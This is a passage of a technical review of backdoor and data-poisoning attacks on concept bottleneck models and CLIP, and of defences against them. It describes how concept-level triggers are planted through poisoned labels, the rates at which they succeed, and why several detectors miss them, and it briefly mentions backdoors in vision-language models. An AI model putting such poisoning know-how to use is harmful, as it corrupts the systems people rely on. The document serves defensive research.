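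The closest measurement of concepts under a pixel trigger comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In *C2 ATTACK*, Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on small photographs from CIFAR-10, once with clean data and once with a pixel-patch backdoor. They then used a separate tool to list the five concepts most strongly associated with each of four attention heads, which are components of the network. Adding the patch to the input left 17 of the 20 concepts unchanged in the clean model but only 6 in the backdoored one. In the backdoored model, the concepts for three heads changed almost completely, while those for the fourth stayed the same.

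This suggests that a pixel trigger can visibly affect concepts, and that a defender who checks only a few components could miss the effect. It doesn't show that a person would understand the change. The tool listed concepts such as "bathrooms" and "minibike" for a dataset of animals and vehicles, so the names already described the images poorly. CLIP also lacks the concept loss that would discourage such large shifts in a CBM.

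### Natural concepts as triggers

An attacker might be able to set off a backdoor with an unaltered picture. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, describes semantic triggers, which are ordinary features of a scene such as the colour of someone's clothes. Hu and colleagues built a backdoor of this kind in CLIP. They scored every training image for a chosen concept, relabelled the highest-scoring 1% as the target class, and left the pixels unchanged. Test images that scored high for that concept then acted as triggered inputs.

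| Dataset | ASR over ten trigger concepts | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned | Clean accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 98.1% | 96.4–97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5–96.4% | 85.7% | 83.6–85.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 90.0–93.6% | 76.6% | 73.7–76.2% |

The attack's success rate stayed above 80% on all three datasets against five defences designed for conventional backdoors. The same defences cut the success rate of a simple pixel patch to about 3% or less.

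One of the 100% results means little, because both the trigger concept and the target class were "airplane". CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, so the images with the highest "oven" or "cushion" scores probably show neither an oven nor a cushion. In a comparison that used visible objects or attributes as triggers, success was only 31% to 60% for seven of the same concepts. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that an internal concept score can act as a trigger than that the named thing in a photograph can. *Backdooring VLMs via Concept-Driven Triggers*, a workshop paper on models that answer in text, reports success with both concrete and abstract visual concepts on photographs from Flickr.

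The attacker in Hu and colleagues' study controls training, and CLIP has no bottleneck, so their success rates do not carry over to CBMs. The CAT results also suggest a practical obstacle. A 20-concept trigger is so rare in real birds that an attacker would have to manufacture an image. Real birds can easily match a two-concept trigger, but CAT+ was much weaker with a trigger that small. Such a trigger would also fire on ordinary photographs and reduce clean accuracy.

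If an attacker did make a natural trigger work in a CBM, comparing the predicted concepts with the photograph would not expose it. The bird would actually have the hooked bill and striped tail that g predicted, and the only fault would be in how f had learned to map those concepts to a class.

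## Looking for triggers in concept values

A defender can look for a concept trigger in the stored labels before training, in the label predictor f after training, and in the concept vectors that g outputs for new photographs. Lai and colleagues tested whether people and an AI model could spot triggered vectors by reading them, and tried one automatic detector that searches pixels. Researchers developed most other methods for ordinary images or tables, so this section must use simple arithmetic instead of experiments on CBMs.

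### Reading concept vectors by eye

For the reading test, Lai and colleagues mixed 30 poisoned and 30 clean concept vectors from CUB. Three computer vision experts each tried to pick out the poisoned ones, as did GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that accepts images and text, in three separate runs. The number of vectors each reader flagged can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Reader | Poisoned vectors flagged (of 30) | Clean vectors flagged (of 30) | Accuracy | F1 score |
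|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 30 | 29 | 51.7% | 0.674 |
| Expert 2 | 8 | 9 | 48.3% | 0.340 |
| Expert 3 | 1 | 2 | 48.3% | 0.061 |
| GPT-4V, run 1 | 26 | 30 | 43.3% | 0.605 |
| GPT-4V, run 2 | 28 | 30 | 46.7% | 0.636 |
| GPT-4V, run 3 | 29 | 30 | 48.3% | 0.652 |

Guessing gives 50% on average, and with 60 vectors a guesser would usually score between 37% and 63%. Every reader falls in that range.

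The F1 scores look more varied, but they don't show any skill either. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged vectors that are poisoned, with recall R, the share of poisoned vectors that the reader flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Flagging all 60 vectors without looking gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1.0 and an F1 of 0.667. Expert 1 flagged 59 and had an F1 of 0.674. GPT-4V flagged every clean vector in all three runs, so the few vectors it did not flag were all poisoned.

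The test was also strange. The instructions stated that exactly 30 vectors were poisoned, yet one expert flagged 59 and another flagged three. They also barred the experts from relying on the photographs or class labels, which ruled out the obvious check of comparing the concepts with the bird. The published GPT-4V prompt supplied an image and its concepts and requested a 1 for "poisoned" or a 0 otherwise. It included no clean example and did not explain what poisoning means.

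Comparing the vectors with each other would probably have been much easier. Suppose all 30 poisoned vectors carried the same CAT trigger, which sets 20 concepts to 1. Each of those concepts would then be on in at least 30 of the 60 vectors, while a concept that applies to 10% of birds would normally be on in about six, so adding up each column would expose the trigger. Lai and colleagues do not give the trigger size or attack variant for this test, so this is a guess about their sample, but the same reasoning applies to any fixed trigger of reasonable size.

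The journal version appeared in April 2026 but tests no model newer than GPT-4V. Current models are far more capable and can write code to compare all the vectors at once, so the result is weak evidence about what an AI reviewer would find today.

### Are the triggers "statistically indistinguishable"?

The journal version's abstract describes CAT+ as "statistically indistinguishable from natural data". The preprint's abstract lacks this phrase, and Lai and colleagues report no statistical test that would support it. As evidence, they offer the reading test, the failure of the pixel detector, and an argument that rare combinations of attributes also occur in nature, so a poisoned record looks like an unusual real bird.

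Their main results contradict the claim. The label predictor f receives only concept values. In the CUB model with 10% CAT+ poisoning, f assigned 93.01% of triggered vectors to class 0. Clean accuracy was 75.53%, so f can have misassigned at most about a quarter of the untriggered vectors from other classes to class 0. If triggered and untriggered vectors had the same distribution, f would assign both to class 0 at the same rate.

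A defender doesn't have the poisoned labels used to train f to make this distinction, so finding the trigger could still be hard in practice, depending on which checks the defender runs.

### Counting class labels

The cheapest check is to count the training examples in each class, since dirty-label poisoning enlarges the target class.

CUB's standard training set has about 6,000 photographs, or 30 per species, and AwA's has about 373 per animal.

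| Dataset | Injection rate | Real examples in target class | Poisoned examples added | Poisoned share of class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 1% | 30 | 60 | 67% |
| CUB | 5% | 30 | 300 | 91% |
| CUB | 10% | 30 | 600 | 95% |
| AwA | 1% | 373 | 187 | 33% |
| AwA | 2% | 373 | 373 | 50% |
| AwA | 5% | 373 | 933 | 71% |
| AwA | 10% | 373 | 1,865 | 83% |

On CUB, even the weakest attack that Lai and colleagues tried triples the size of the target class. At 5%, the class has 330 photographs, while nearly every other species has about 28 or 29. Checking class sizes would have caught all of the main CUB attacks before training began, without inspecting any concepts.

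It is less reliable on AwA, where classes differ in size. A class with 560 photographs instead of 373 might not stand out, although one with 1,300 probably would.

Clean-label poisoning leaves the counts unchanged, but the size of the target class then limits the injection rate to about 0.5% on CUB and 2% for an average AwA class. Lai and colleagues define this version of the attack but report no results for it.

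### Checking combinations of concepts

Next, the defender can search the supplied concept labels for concepts that contradict each other within a record, or for the same unusual combination in many records.

Some contradictions follow from how the attributes are grouped. A bird has only one bill length, so a record with two is wrong. Research on backdoors in tables uses the same kind of rule. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* that when a table stores a category as several yes-or-no columns, exactly one should be 1. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) add in *CatBack* that a defender could easily find and remove a trigger that switches on more than one of these columns.

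A CAT trigger can break this rule because it overwrites only the trigger concepts. If it switches on "bill is longer than the head", the crow's original bill length stays on too. But many CUB groups describe colours, and these provide no firm rule because a belly can be both black and white. CAT+ can also avoid a contradiction, since its triggers can mix ones and zeros and might switch off the clashing value.

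Annotation errors cause false alarms with this check. If each of the 116 concept labels had a 5% chance of being wrong, an average record would contain about six mistakes, and almost every record would contain at least one. Suppose a rule catches every poisoned CUB record but also flags 10% of the clean ones. At a 5% injection rate, it would flag 300 poisoned and about 570 clean records. At 1%, it would flag 60 poisoned and about 590 clean records, so only one alarm in eleven would be real. Lai and colleagues have this difficulty in mind when they argue that incomplete and subjective labels help hide the attack.

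Random errors matter much less when the defender looks for repeated combinations, because careless annotators don't make the same 20 mistakes on hundreds of birds. To show how strong the signal could be, the table gives the expected number of records in which all the concepts in a chosen trigger set are on, assuming each is normally on for 10% of 6,000 birds and the concepts are independent.

| Trigger concepts checked together | No poisoning | 1% injected | 5% injected |
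|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 654 | 870 |
| 2 | 60 | 119 | 357 |
| 3 | 6 | 66 | 306 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 61 | 301 |

At a 1% injection rate, the number of images with any one trigger concept rises by only 9%, but the number with all three is eleven times its normal value. CUB's 116 concepts form 253,460 sets of three, and a computer can quickly count the images that contain each set.

Real concepts are correlated. Birds with a white belly often have a white breast and a white throat, so many sets of three concepts are naturally common. The defender would need to compare the counts with those in a trusted sample, or with the counts expected from pairs of concepts. Systematic annotation errors could also cause false alarms, for example if one worker labelled hundreds of photographs and always called rufous feathers red.

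An attack on tabular data shows why checking one concept at a time is not enough. Pleiter and colleagues built a trigger from three features, each set to its most common value in the dataset. None of these values looks odd alone, but no clean record contained all three. In most cases the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time with at most 3% of the data poisoned. Tajalli and colleagues added a fixed shift to each row, so the final values differ from row to row, and they report that this attack gets past popular outlier detectors. CAT should be easier to detect because it writes identical values into every poisoned record, but Lai and colleagues did not run a co-occurrence check on their poisoned data.

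### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Two older detectors use hidden activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output, to look for a separate group of examples within each class.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues train a network on the suspect data. They record the last hidden layer's activations for every training example, reduce them to ten dimensions, and split each class into two clusters. They expect a real speed limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker to produce different activations, because the network labels each one "speed limit" for a different reason.

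The clustering method always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender needs a way to tell whether one is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three:

- A cluster is suspicious if it is much smaller than the other. Clean classes split between roughly 50/50 and 70/30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85/15.
- The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. Most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15, and clean ones scored 0.11 or less.
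- The defender can retrain without one cluster and then classify its examples. Poisoned examples mostly return to their original class. This worked best.

On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the method separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels gave 58.6%.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each example instead of clustering them. For each class, they subtract the average activation vector and find the direction v in which the examples vary most. The outlier score of example i is

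$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where r_i is its activation vector and r̄ is the class average. They remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain. On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 were enough to plant a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. Removing the outliers often brought the misclassification rate to within one percentage point of a clean model's. The method failed on raw pixels, where the trigger's signal was too weak.

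A defender could apply either method to the hidden layer of f, to the concept vectors that g outputs, or to the supplied concept labels. The failures on raw pixels may not carry over to concepts, because a one-pixel trigger changes only three of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, whereas a 20-concept trigger sets 17% of a CUB concept vector. A two-concept trigger might still be hard to detect, since *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as a case where even hidden activations separate poorly.

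The bigger obstacle is that both methods assume poisoned examples are a minority of their class, but they are the majority at every injection rate Lai and colleagues tried on CUB. With 300 poisoned and 30 real albatross photographs, the small cluster contains the real albatrosses, so a defender following the size rule would delete them and keep the poisoned examples. Outlier scores fail in the same way, because the class average lies close to the poisoned examples and the real ones look unusual. On AwA, poisoned examples make up half of an average class even at a 2% injection rate, the lowest tested there.

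On CUB, poisoned images are a minority of the class only when the injection rate is below about 0.5%. For that case, Tran and colleagues prove that their method separates poisoned from clean images almost completely if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of each group in any direction.

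Suppose the albatross class has 30 real examples and 20 poisoned ones, so ε is 0.4 and the required distance is 15σ². If each of the 20 trigger concepts is on in 10% of the real examples and all of the poisoned ones, those concepts contribute 20 × 0.9², or 16.2, to the distance, so the condition holds if σ² is at most about 1.1. A single yes-or-no concept has a variance of at most 0.25, but five concepts that always change together can reach 1.25, so correlated concepts could break the guarantee. CAT+ would be harder to detect than CAT here because it picks values that real albatrosses often have, which moves the average less.

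The defender should count class labels first, because the usual rule about which cluster to delete no longer applies if a class has grown far beyond its expected size. Pleiter and colleagues found that spectral signatures worked best of three defences on tabular data, though an attacker who knew about the defence got past it in most cases.

### Searching the trained model for a trigger

If the training data is unavailable, the defender can search the trained model for a trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced the best-known method in *Neural Cleanse*. If a model has a backdoor, a small change should be enough to push almost any image into the target class, while other classes should need larger changes.

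The method starts with clean images and takes each class k in turn. It searches for a mask m, which selects the pixels to overwrite, and a pattern Δ, which gives their new colours:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(F((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\,k\big) + \lambda\sum_j m_j$$

Here F is the whole classifier and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The first term pushes the altered images into class k, and the second keeps the mask small. The search adjusts λ until the pattern sends more than 99% of the images to class k. Each class then gets an anomaly index, which is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. A class is suspicious if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested had an index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2.

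Lai and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a CUB model with a 20-concept CAT trigger, a 10% injection rate and class 0 as the target. These are four of the 200 results.

| Class | Mask size | Anomaly index | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the real target) | 25,233 | 1.04 | No |
| 2 | 25,490 | 2.51 | No, because the mask is large |
| 16 | 24,659 | 2.24 | Yes |
| 44 | 24,596 | 2.60 | Yes |

The published indices imply a median of about 25,051, so the target class needed a slightly larger change than a typical class. The smallest mask in the table, for class 44, is less than 2% below the median. Among 200 normally distributed values, about four or five would exceed the threshold of 2 on the small side by chance, so two flags are not evidence of a backdoor.

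The method is known to flag the wrong classes. On a model that recognises 1,283 faces, Wang and colleagues found the real target but also flagged 23 clean classes. In *Capacity Overflow* (2026), natural variation in trigger size led Neural Cleanse to flag the wrong traffic signs, although that attack keeps its backdoor dormant during the inspection. In one example from *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search found a near-perfect trigger for an unpoisoned class.

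Lai and colleagues conclude that concept triggers evade standard defences because the triggers are discrete and look like natural variation. A simpler explanation is that Neural Cleanse searched for a small pixel pattern and CAT does not plant one. The test shows that a pixel search can miss a concept trigger, but not that the trigger is hard to find.

### Running the search on concepts

The same search could run on concepts. The defender would pass clean photographs through g once, save the concept vectors, and then look for the smallest set of concept changes that makes f predict class k:

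$$\min_{m,t}\; \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot g(x) + m\odot t),\,k\big) + \lambda\sum_j m_j$$

Now m selects concepts and t gives their new values. Each has only 116 entries on CUB, so the defender could build the trigger one concept at a time, without gradients. Each step has at most 232 options (116 concepts with two values each), so twenty steps for each of 200 classes would take fewer than a million trials of a very small network. If f is linear, the defender can work out much of the trigger from f's weights, since switching on concept j raises the score of class k relative to class y by the difference between their weights for j.

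The defender could also check whether the resulting concepts describe the target class. If "red eyes, striped tail, yellow crown" made the classifier label most birds as albatrosses, the defender could see from a field guide that the combination doesn't fit an albatross. This should work better against CAT, which uses concepts unrelated to the target, than against CAT+, whose trigger may resemble a real albatross.

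Two problems are likely. First, setting enough concepts to the values of a real crow should make f predict "crow" with or without a backdoor, and the same holds for every other class. A planted trigger would stand out only if it needed clearly fewer concepts than that. Second, the planted trigger may be too weak for the usual threshold. The CAT model in the Neural Cleanse test had a success rate of 59.28%, so a search that requires 99% would have to add more concepts, which would make the target class look less unusual.

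Nobody seems to have published such a search on a CBM. The closest work is by Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. They split an ordinary network into a part that computes hidden features and a part that turns those features into a class, much like g and f. They then search for a mask over the features. Hidden features have no names or fixed range, so the search could find feature values that no image produces. To prevent this, they train a generator at the same time that must produce those values by modestly changing real images. They flag a class if the resulting trigger works on more than 80% of images. Across four datasets and seven attacks, the method distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with an average accuracy of 93%. *UNICORN* (2023) also searches for triggers through intermediate activations.

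Adding such a generator to a concept search would also show whether any picture can produce the suspicious concept values.

Results on tabular data are less encouraging. Table rows, like concept vectors, are short lists of named values, and Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoors from Tajalli and colleagues' attack on them. But their trigger shifts every feature by a different amount, so it lacks the small, fixed form of CAT's trigger.

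### Monitoring new photographs

Once the model is in use, the defender can check each new photograph's concept vector before accepting the predicted class. The simplest check is to compare the vector with known clean ones and flag the photograph if it is too far from all of them. For a CAT trigger on CUB, even counting the active concepts might help. If a clean bird usually has about 25 active concepts, a trigger that switches on nearly 20 more would be easy to notice.

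After a 5% attack on CUB, the training set contains about 300 records with the trigger, far more than it has for any real species, so a monitor that used this set as reference data would treat the trigger as normal. Chen and colleagues similarly note that earlier outlier detectors become much less effective without trusted data. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, many detectors that inspect activations also need some trusted examples for calibration.

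A better monitor might compare the concepts with the predicted class. When a CAT trigger makes f classify a crow as an albatross, the other 96 concepts still describe a crow. The defender could take the usual albatross values from a field guide and count how many of the image's concept values differ from them. A CAT+ trigger would reduce these disagreements, but only among its own 20 concepts. The check would be weakest when the real bird resembles the target class, for example if it is another species of albatross. It would also miss a trigger if the altered photograph pushed the remaining concepts towards the target class too.

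The defender could also look for a shift that repeats across inputs. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) treats a backdoor trigger as a roughly constant direction in a network's hidden activations, so adding that direction imitates the trigger. Concept triggers fit this description well because they push the same concepts towards the same values each time. But the defender needs some triggered inputs or a reconstructed trigger to estimate the direction.

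False alarms will probably be a bigger problem here than in the training data, because attacks may be very rare. If one photograph in 10,000 carries a trigger and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of clean photographs, there will be about 100 false alarms for each real attack. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but could miss photographs that activate only part of the trigger. Lai and colleagues did not test a monitor on the altered photographs from their end-to-end attack, so there is no measured detection rate for this case.

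## Correcting or removing suspicious concepts

A defender who suspects certain concepts can correct their values on each photograph, remove them from the model, or fine-tune the model until they no longer affect its predictions. In the first option, called an intervention, a user overwrites the wrong values and runs f again to get a new prediction. This is laborious against a concept trigger because the user may have to correct 20 values on each photograph.

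### How many corrections a trigger needs

Suppose an altered photograph of a crow makes g predict all 20 concepts of a CAT trigger, none of which the crow has. Suppose also that f is linear and that "crow" would lead "albatross" by 6 points without the trigger. If each trigger concept shifts the scores 0.5 points toward "albatross", the full trigger shifts them by 10, and "albatross" leads by 4. Setting nine trigger concepts back to 0 removes 4.5 points of that shift, which is enough to restore "crow".

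How much work the defender has to do depends on whether they know which concepts to check. The table assumes that the crow actually has 25 of the 116 concepts, so g marks 45 as present. It also assumes that a person checks concepts against the photograph in random order without making mistakes.

| Concepts the person checks | Average checks to fix 9 | Average checks to fix all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 known suspects | 9 | 20 |
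| The 45 reported as present | 20 | 44 |
| All 116 | 50 | 111 |

On CUB, CAT switches concepts on, so checking only the concepts reported as present works. CAT+ can also switch concepts off, so the person may have to check the whole list. Checking 50 concepts per photograph may be no easier than identifying the bird directly. In the CAT preprint, Lai and colleagues similarly argue that users would find it hard to handle every concept label at once.

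The figure of nine depends on the made-up weights. The label predictor in the CAT experiments has a hidden layer, so it might stop responding after three corrections or keep responding until 15. An experiment could settle this by correcting trigger concepts one at a time and recording the attack success rate, but nobody seems to have published a test of intervention on a backdoored CBM. The closest thing is a definition in the CAT preprint:

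$$R = P\big(f(S(c \oplus \tilde c)) = \text{target class}\big)$$

Here S is a random change to the triggered concept vector, and R is the chance that the attack still works afterwards. The preprint gives no measured value of R.

### What accidental errors do to a CBM

Researchers have tested corrections on CBMs with accidental labelling errors. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped each concept label in CUB and AwA independently with a fixed probability, the noise rate. They also changed class labels at the same rate, both alone and together with the concept labels. Their main models use independent training and a linear f, and they repeated each run with three random seeds.

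Without noise, the CUB model identified 74.3% of birds correctly. The accuracy fell quickly as they added noise, though much less under joint training.

| Noise rate | Species accuracy, independent | Concept accuracy, independent | Species accuracy, joint | Concept accuracy, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.7% | 93.8% | 75.2% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 69.2% | 78.4% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.1% | 59.8% | 67.6% |
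| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 50.1% | 57.3% |

Wrong concept labels caused nearly all the damage in the main models, and wrong class labels alone caused little. Performance on AwA was more resilient, falling from 86.5% to 77.1% at a noise rate of 30% and to 41.9% at 40%.

The joint model at 40% noise still identified half the birds, although its concept predictions were only slightly better than chance. This looks like leakage. If so, replacing a score with the true concept value might not improve f's predictions much. That matters for CAT because Lai and colleagues attacked jointly trained models, while Park and colleagues ran their main correction experiments on independently trained ones.

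### The susceptible concepts

Noise harmed some concepts much more than others. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average drop across all 112 concepts, and about 23% of the concepts were susceptible. At a noise rate of 40%, the model predicted the susceptible concepts with 39.6% accuracy and the others with 98.6%. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on f were all susceptible.

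They suggest that these concepts are more ambiguous, and that noise overwhelms rare ones. Arithmetic supports the second explanation. If a concept is present in 600 of 6,000 photographs, flipping 40% of its labels leaves 360 correct positives and adds 2,160 false ones, so only one positive label in seven is right. An accuracy below 50% also suggests that g often predicts the more common answer, usually "absent", rather than a random one.

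Correcting even one highly susceptible concept raised species accuracy by around ten points at noise rates of 20% and 30%. But finding these concepts requires a model trained on clean labels, which a defender would not normally have. Park and colleagues therefore rank concepts by the entropy of their predicted probability p:

$$H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Entropy is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. It is only a rough substitute for susceptibility, since the correlation between the two was between 0.30 and 0.41 among the susceptible CUB concepts.

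Their other remedy is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights where small changes barely increase the loss:

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\leq\rho} L(w+\epsilon)$$

At each step, SAM moves the weights w a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. The next table shows species accuracy on CUB for both remedies.

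| Noise rate | Training | No corrections | 5 random | 5 most uncertain | 10 most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Ordinary | 74.3% | 75.6% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| 0% | SAM | 79.0% | 80.1% | 86.2% | 90.9% |
| 20% | Ordinary | 50.3% | 56.2% | 71.2% | 82.0% |
| 20% | SAM | 54.2% | 59.9% | 75.2% | 85.1% |
| 40% | Ordinary | 4.0% | 4.8% | 6.9% | 10.7% |
| 40% | SAM | 5.0% | 5.6% | 8.0% | 12.4% |

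Choosing the right concepts to correct helped much more than SAM did. SAM's benefit is also uncertain, because in a separate comparison with other noise remedies it scored 50.4% at 20% noise, no better than ordinary training did in this table.

Correcting concepts also has limits. Even with every concept corrected, the model trained at 40% noise reached only 53.1% accuracy, compared with 99.8% for the clean model, because f itself had learned from bad labels. These results also depend on each correction being right. When Park and colleagues deliberately entered wrong values, the clean models lost little accuracy from a few mistakes, while the noisy ones lost much more.

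### Why a planted pattern is different

CUB's training set has about 6,000 photographs, each labelled for 116 concepts, which makes about 696,000 concept labels. A 20-concept trigger at a 5% injection rate changes at most 6,000 of them, or 0.9%. The same number of random flips would probably do little harm because they would follow no consistent pattern. The trigger has an effect because it repeats the same pattern in 300 records, always with the same false class label.

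A defender who ranks concepts by entropy could therefore check the wrong ones first. A trigger value written directly into the concept layer is exactly 0 or 1, so it has zero entropy and goes to the bottom of the list. With 20 such values among 116, the defender would check the other 96 first. A trigger that comes from an altered photograph might be easier to find. If the photograph raises a concept's predicted value only to 0.7, the entropy is 0.88 bits, compared with 0.37 for an ordinary prediction of 0.93. The attacker could avoid this by training the image generator to produce images that lead to more confident concept predictions.

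SAM's effect is harder to predict. In joint training, it might make g less likely to memorise the false concept labels. In independent training, there is no obvious reason why SAM would stop f from learning a pattern that predicts the class so well.

Park and colleagues also tested less random kinds of noise. Errors within related groups of concepts, such as wing colours, did roughly as much harm as independent flips. In another test, they changed concept labels only in records whose class label was also wrong, as dirty-label poisoning does. Entropy still correlated with susceptibility, at 0.55 to 0.65 among susceptible concepts. But these errors had no fixed pattern or target class, so the test does not show that the remedies would stop a backdoor. Lai and colleagues draw the same distinction between noise and poisoning in the journal version of CAT, and add that standard robustness measures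 often fail against targeted attacks. They did not try Park and colleagues' remedies on their attack.

### Letting a second model make the corrections

A second model could check far more concepts than a person could, if its answers are reliable. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to label each CUB species using the existing concept list. A CBM trained on these labels reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 74.3% for human labels. They report that the two sets of labels agreed only 21.8% of the time, but this is unlikely to be the share of matching yes-or-no answers, because a CBM trained on labels that were 78% wrong could hardly have done so well. ChatGPT labelled species rather than individual photographs, so the experiment is weak evidence about current models that can take each photograph as input.

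Automatic correction can also change the classifier itself. *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) uses a CBM to explain an ordinary network's errors and then modifies the network, so the correction applies to more than one image. This would be more useful against a backdoor than correcting images one at a time, which leaves the hidden rule in f.

### Removing a group of concepts

If the suspicious concepts all belong to one group, such as eye colours, the defender can delete the group and retrain. Nobody seems to have measured how much this degrades a backdoored CBM's performance, but Lai and colleagues' ConceptGuard experiments provide a useful comparison. ConceptGuard divides the concepts into groups and trains a separate classifier on each group.

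| Dataset | All concepts, no attack | Average for one group, no attack | Average for one group, CAT | Average for one group, CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 4 groups | 81.65% | 78.78% | 74.20% | 73.96% |
| AwA, 6 groups | 90.46% | 89.28% | 86.89% | 86.97% |

A CUB classifier with only one of the four concept groups lost 2.9 points of accuracy on average, so removing just one group should usually reduce accuracy by less. The small loss may be partly due to leakage, though, which could keep the classifier accurate without some of its named concepts but would make its explanations less trustworthy.

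The attacked classifiers lost more because deleting concepts does not repair the class labels. If the defender removes every trigger concept but keeps the 300 poisoned records, those records pair ordinary crow concepts with the label "albatross", so f is still trained on wrong labels. A defender who knows the trigger should use it to find and delete the poisoned records, which removes 5% of the training set and keeps every concept.

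Removing one group of concepts may also leave much of the trigger in place. If a 20-concept trigger has five concepts in each of four groups, a model retrained without one group can still learn a trigger from the other 15. CAT+ succeeded 32.43% of the time with a 15-concept trigger at a 5% injection rate, though the concepts in that test might differ from the 15 left after a deletion.

The defender could instead keep a classifier for each group and ignore any group that disagrees with the others on a photograph. This avoids retraining whenever a group looks suspicious, but the classifiers often disagree even without an attack. The weakest of the four clean CUB classifiers was wrong on 22% of photographs. If the four made independent errors, at least one would be wrong on 62%. Their errors probably overlap, so the true figure should be lower, but disagreement alone would still be a poor sign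 of an attack. Lai and colleagues tested a majority vote, which can outvote a bad group without first identifying it, but they did not test a rule that identifies and excludes a group.

### Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense

A defender can also try to remove the hidden rule by fine-tuning the model on trusted data. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) does this for ordinary image classifiers. The method, PGBD, starts with the backdoored model and a small set of clean images, typically about 5% of the training data. It assumes that a trigger moves an image's internal activations towards those of the target class, and fine-tunes the model to discourage that movement.

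1. The defender runs the clean images through the model and records the activations at its last convolutional layer.
2. For each class c, the defender computes a prototype P_c, a typical activation vector. In the experiments, this is the average of three cluster centres.
3. The defender uses a tool such as Neural Cleanse to infer the target class t, then computes the direction V_c = P_t − P_c from each class to the target.
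4. The defender fine-tunes the model on the clean images with an extra penalty for movement in that direction.

If a(x) is the activation vector of image x, the penalty is

$$L_s = \frac{\nabla L_p\cdot V_c}{\lVert\nabla L_p\rVert\,\lVert V_c\rVert}, \qquad L_p = \lVert a(x)-P_c\rVert^2$$

The gradient of L_p with respect to the activations points from the class prototype towards the image's position. L_s is therefore the cosine of the angle between the image's displacement from that prototype and the direction of the target. If the crow prototype is at (0, 0), the albatross prototype is at (4, 0) and a crow photograph lands at (1, 1), the cosine is 0.71. Moving the photograph to (−1, 1) lowers the cosine to −0.71. The full loss is L_o + λL_s, where L_o is the usual classification loss and λ is 10. Fine-tuning takes 35 passes through the clean data, each lasting 35 to 45 seconds on one older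 graphics card.

The defender has no triggered images, so they don't know the trigger's true direction. Amula and colleagues found that V_c matched the true direction well in the later layers of a test network. They can also map the prototypes into the feature space of DINO, a large pretrained image model. This preserves more clean accuracy but removes slightly less of the backdoor.

They tested patches, changes spread across the whole image, and semantic triggers on faces. The first four rows below are averages over three or four datasets.

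| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 88.67% | 4.81% | 78.33% | 75.17% |
| Trojan patch | 99.64% | 6.99% | 79.53% | 70.96% |
| Blended (visible, whole image) | 96.08% | 4.92% | 79.44% | 68.94% |
| WaNet (imperceptible, whole image) | 90.40% | 0.90% | 83.95% | 81.77% |
| Signal (clean-label) | 89.04% | 0.31% | 92.90% | 87.18% |
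| Sunglasses | 86.19% | 4.97% | 93.33% | 71.67% |
| Tattoo | 72.10% | 2.40% | 78.40% | 86.53% |
| Face mask | 99.69% | 3.33% | 69.23% | 63.46% |

PGBD largely removed every backdoor, but sometimes greatly reduced accuracy. Repairing the sunglasses backdoor lowered accuracy by nearly 22 points. A rival method that fine-tunes with SAM kept accuracy at 89.35% in that case, but the attack still worked 25.97% of the time. PGBD was also weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, as many as CUB. Attacks on that dataset still succeeded 14% to 21% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from about 57% to between 41% and 48%.

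Amula and colleagues describe their face results as the first successful defence against semantic triggers, but each face test used only ten people. The sunglasses appeared in real photographs, while Snapchat filters added the tattoos and masks. In the tattoo test, ordinary fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 78.40% to 92.31%, so the starting model was probably undertrained.

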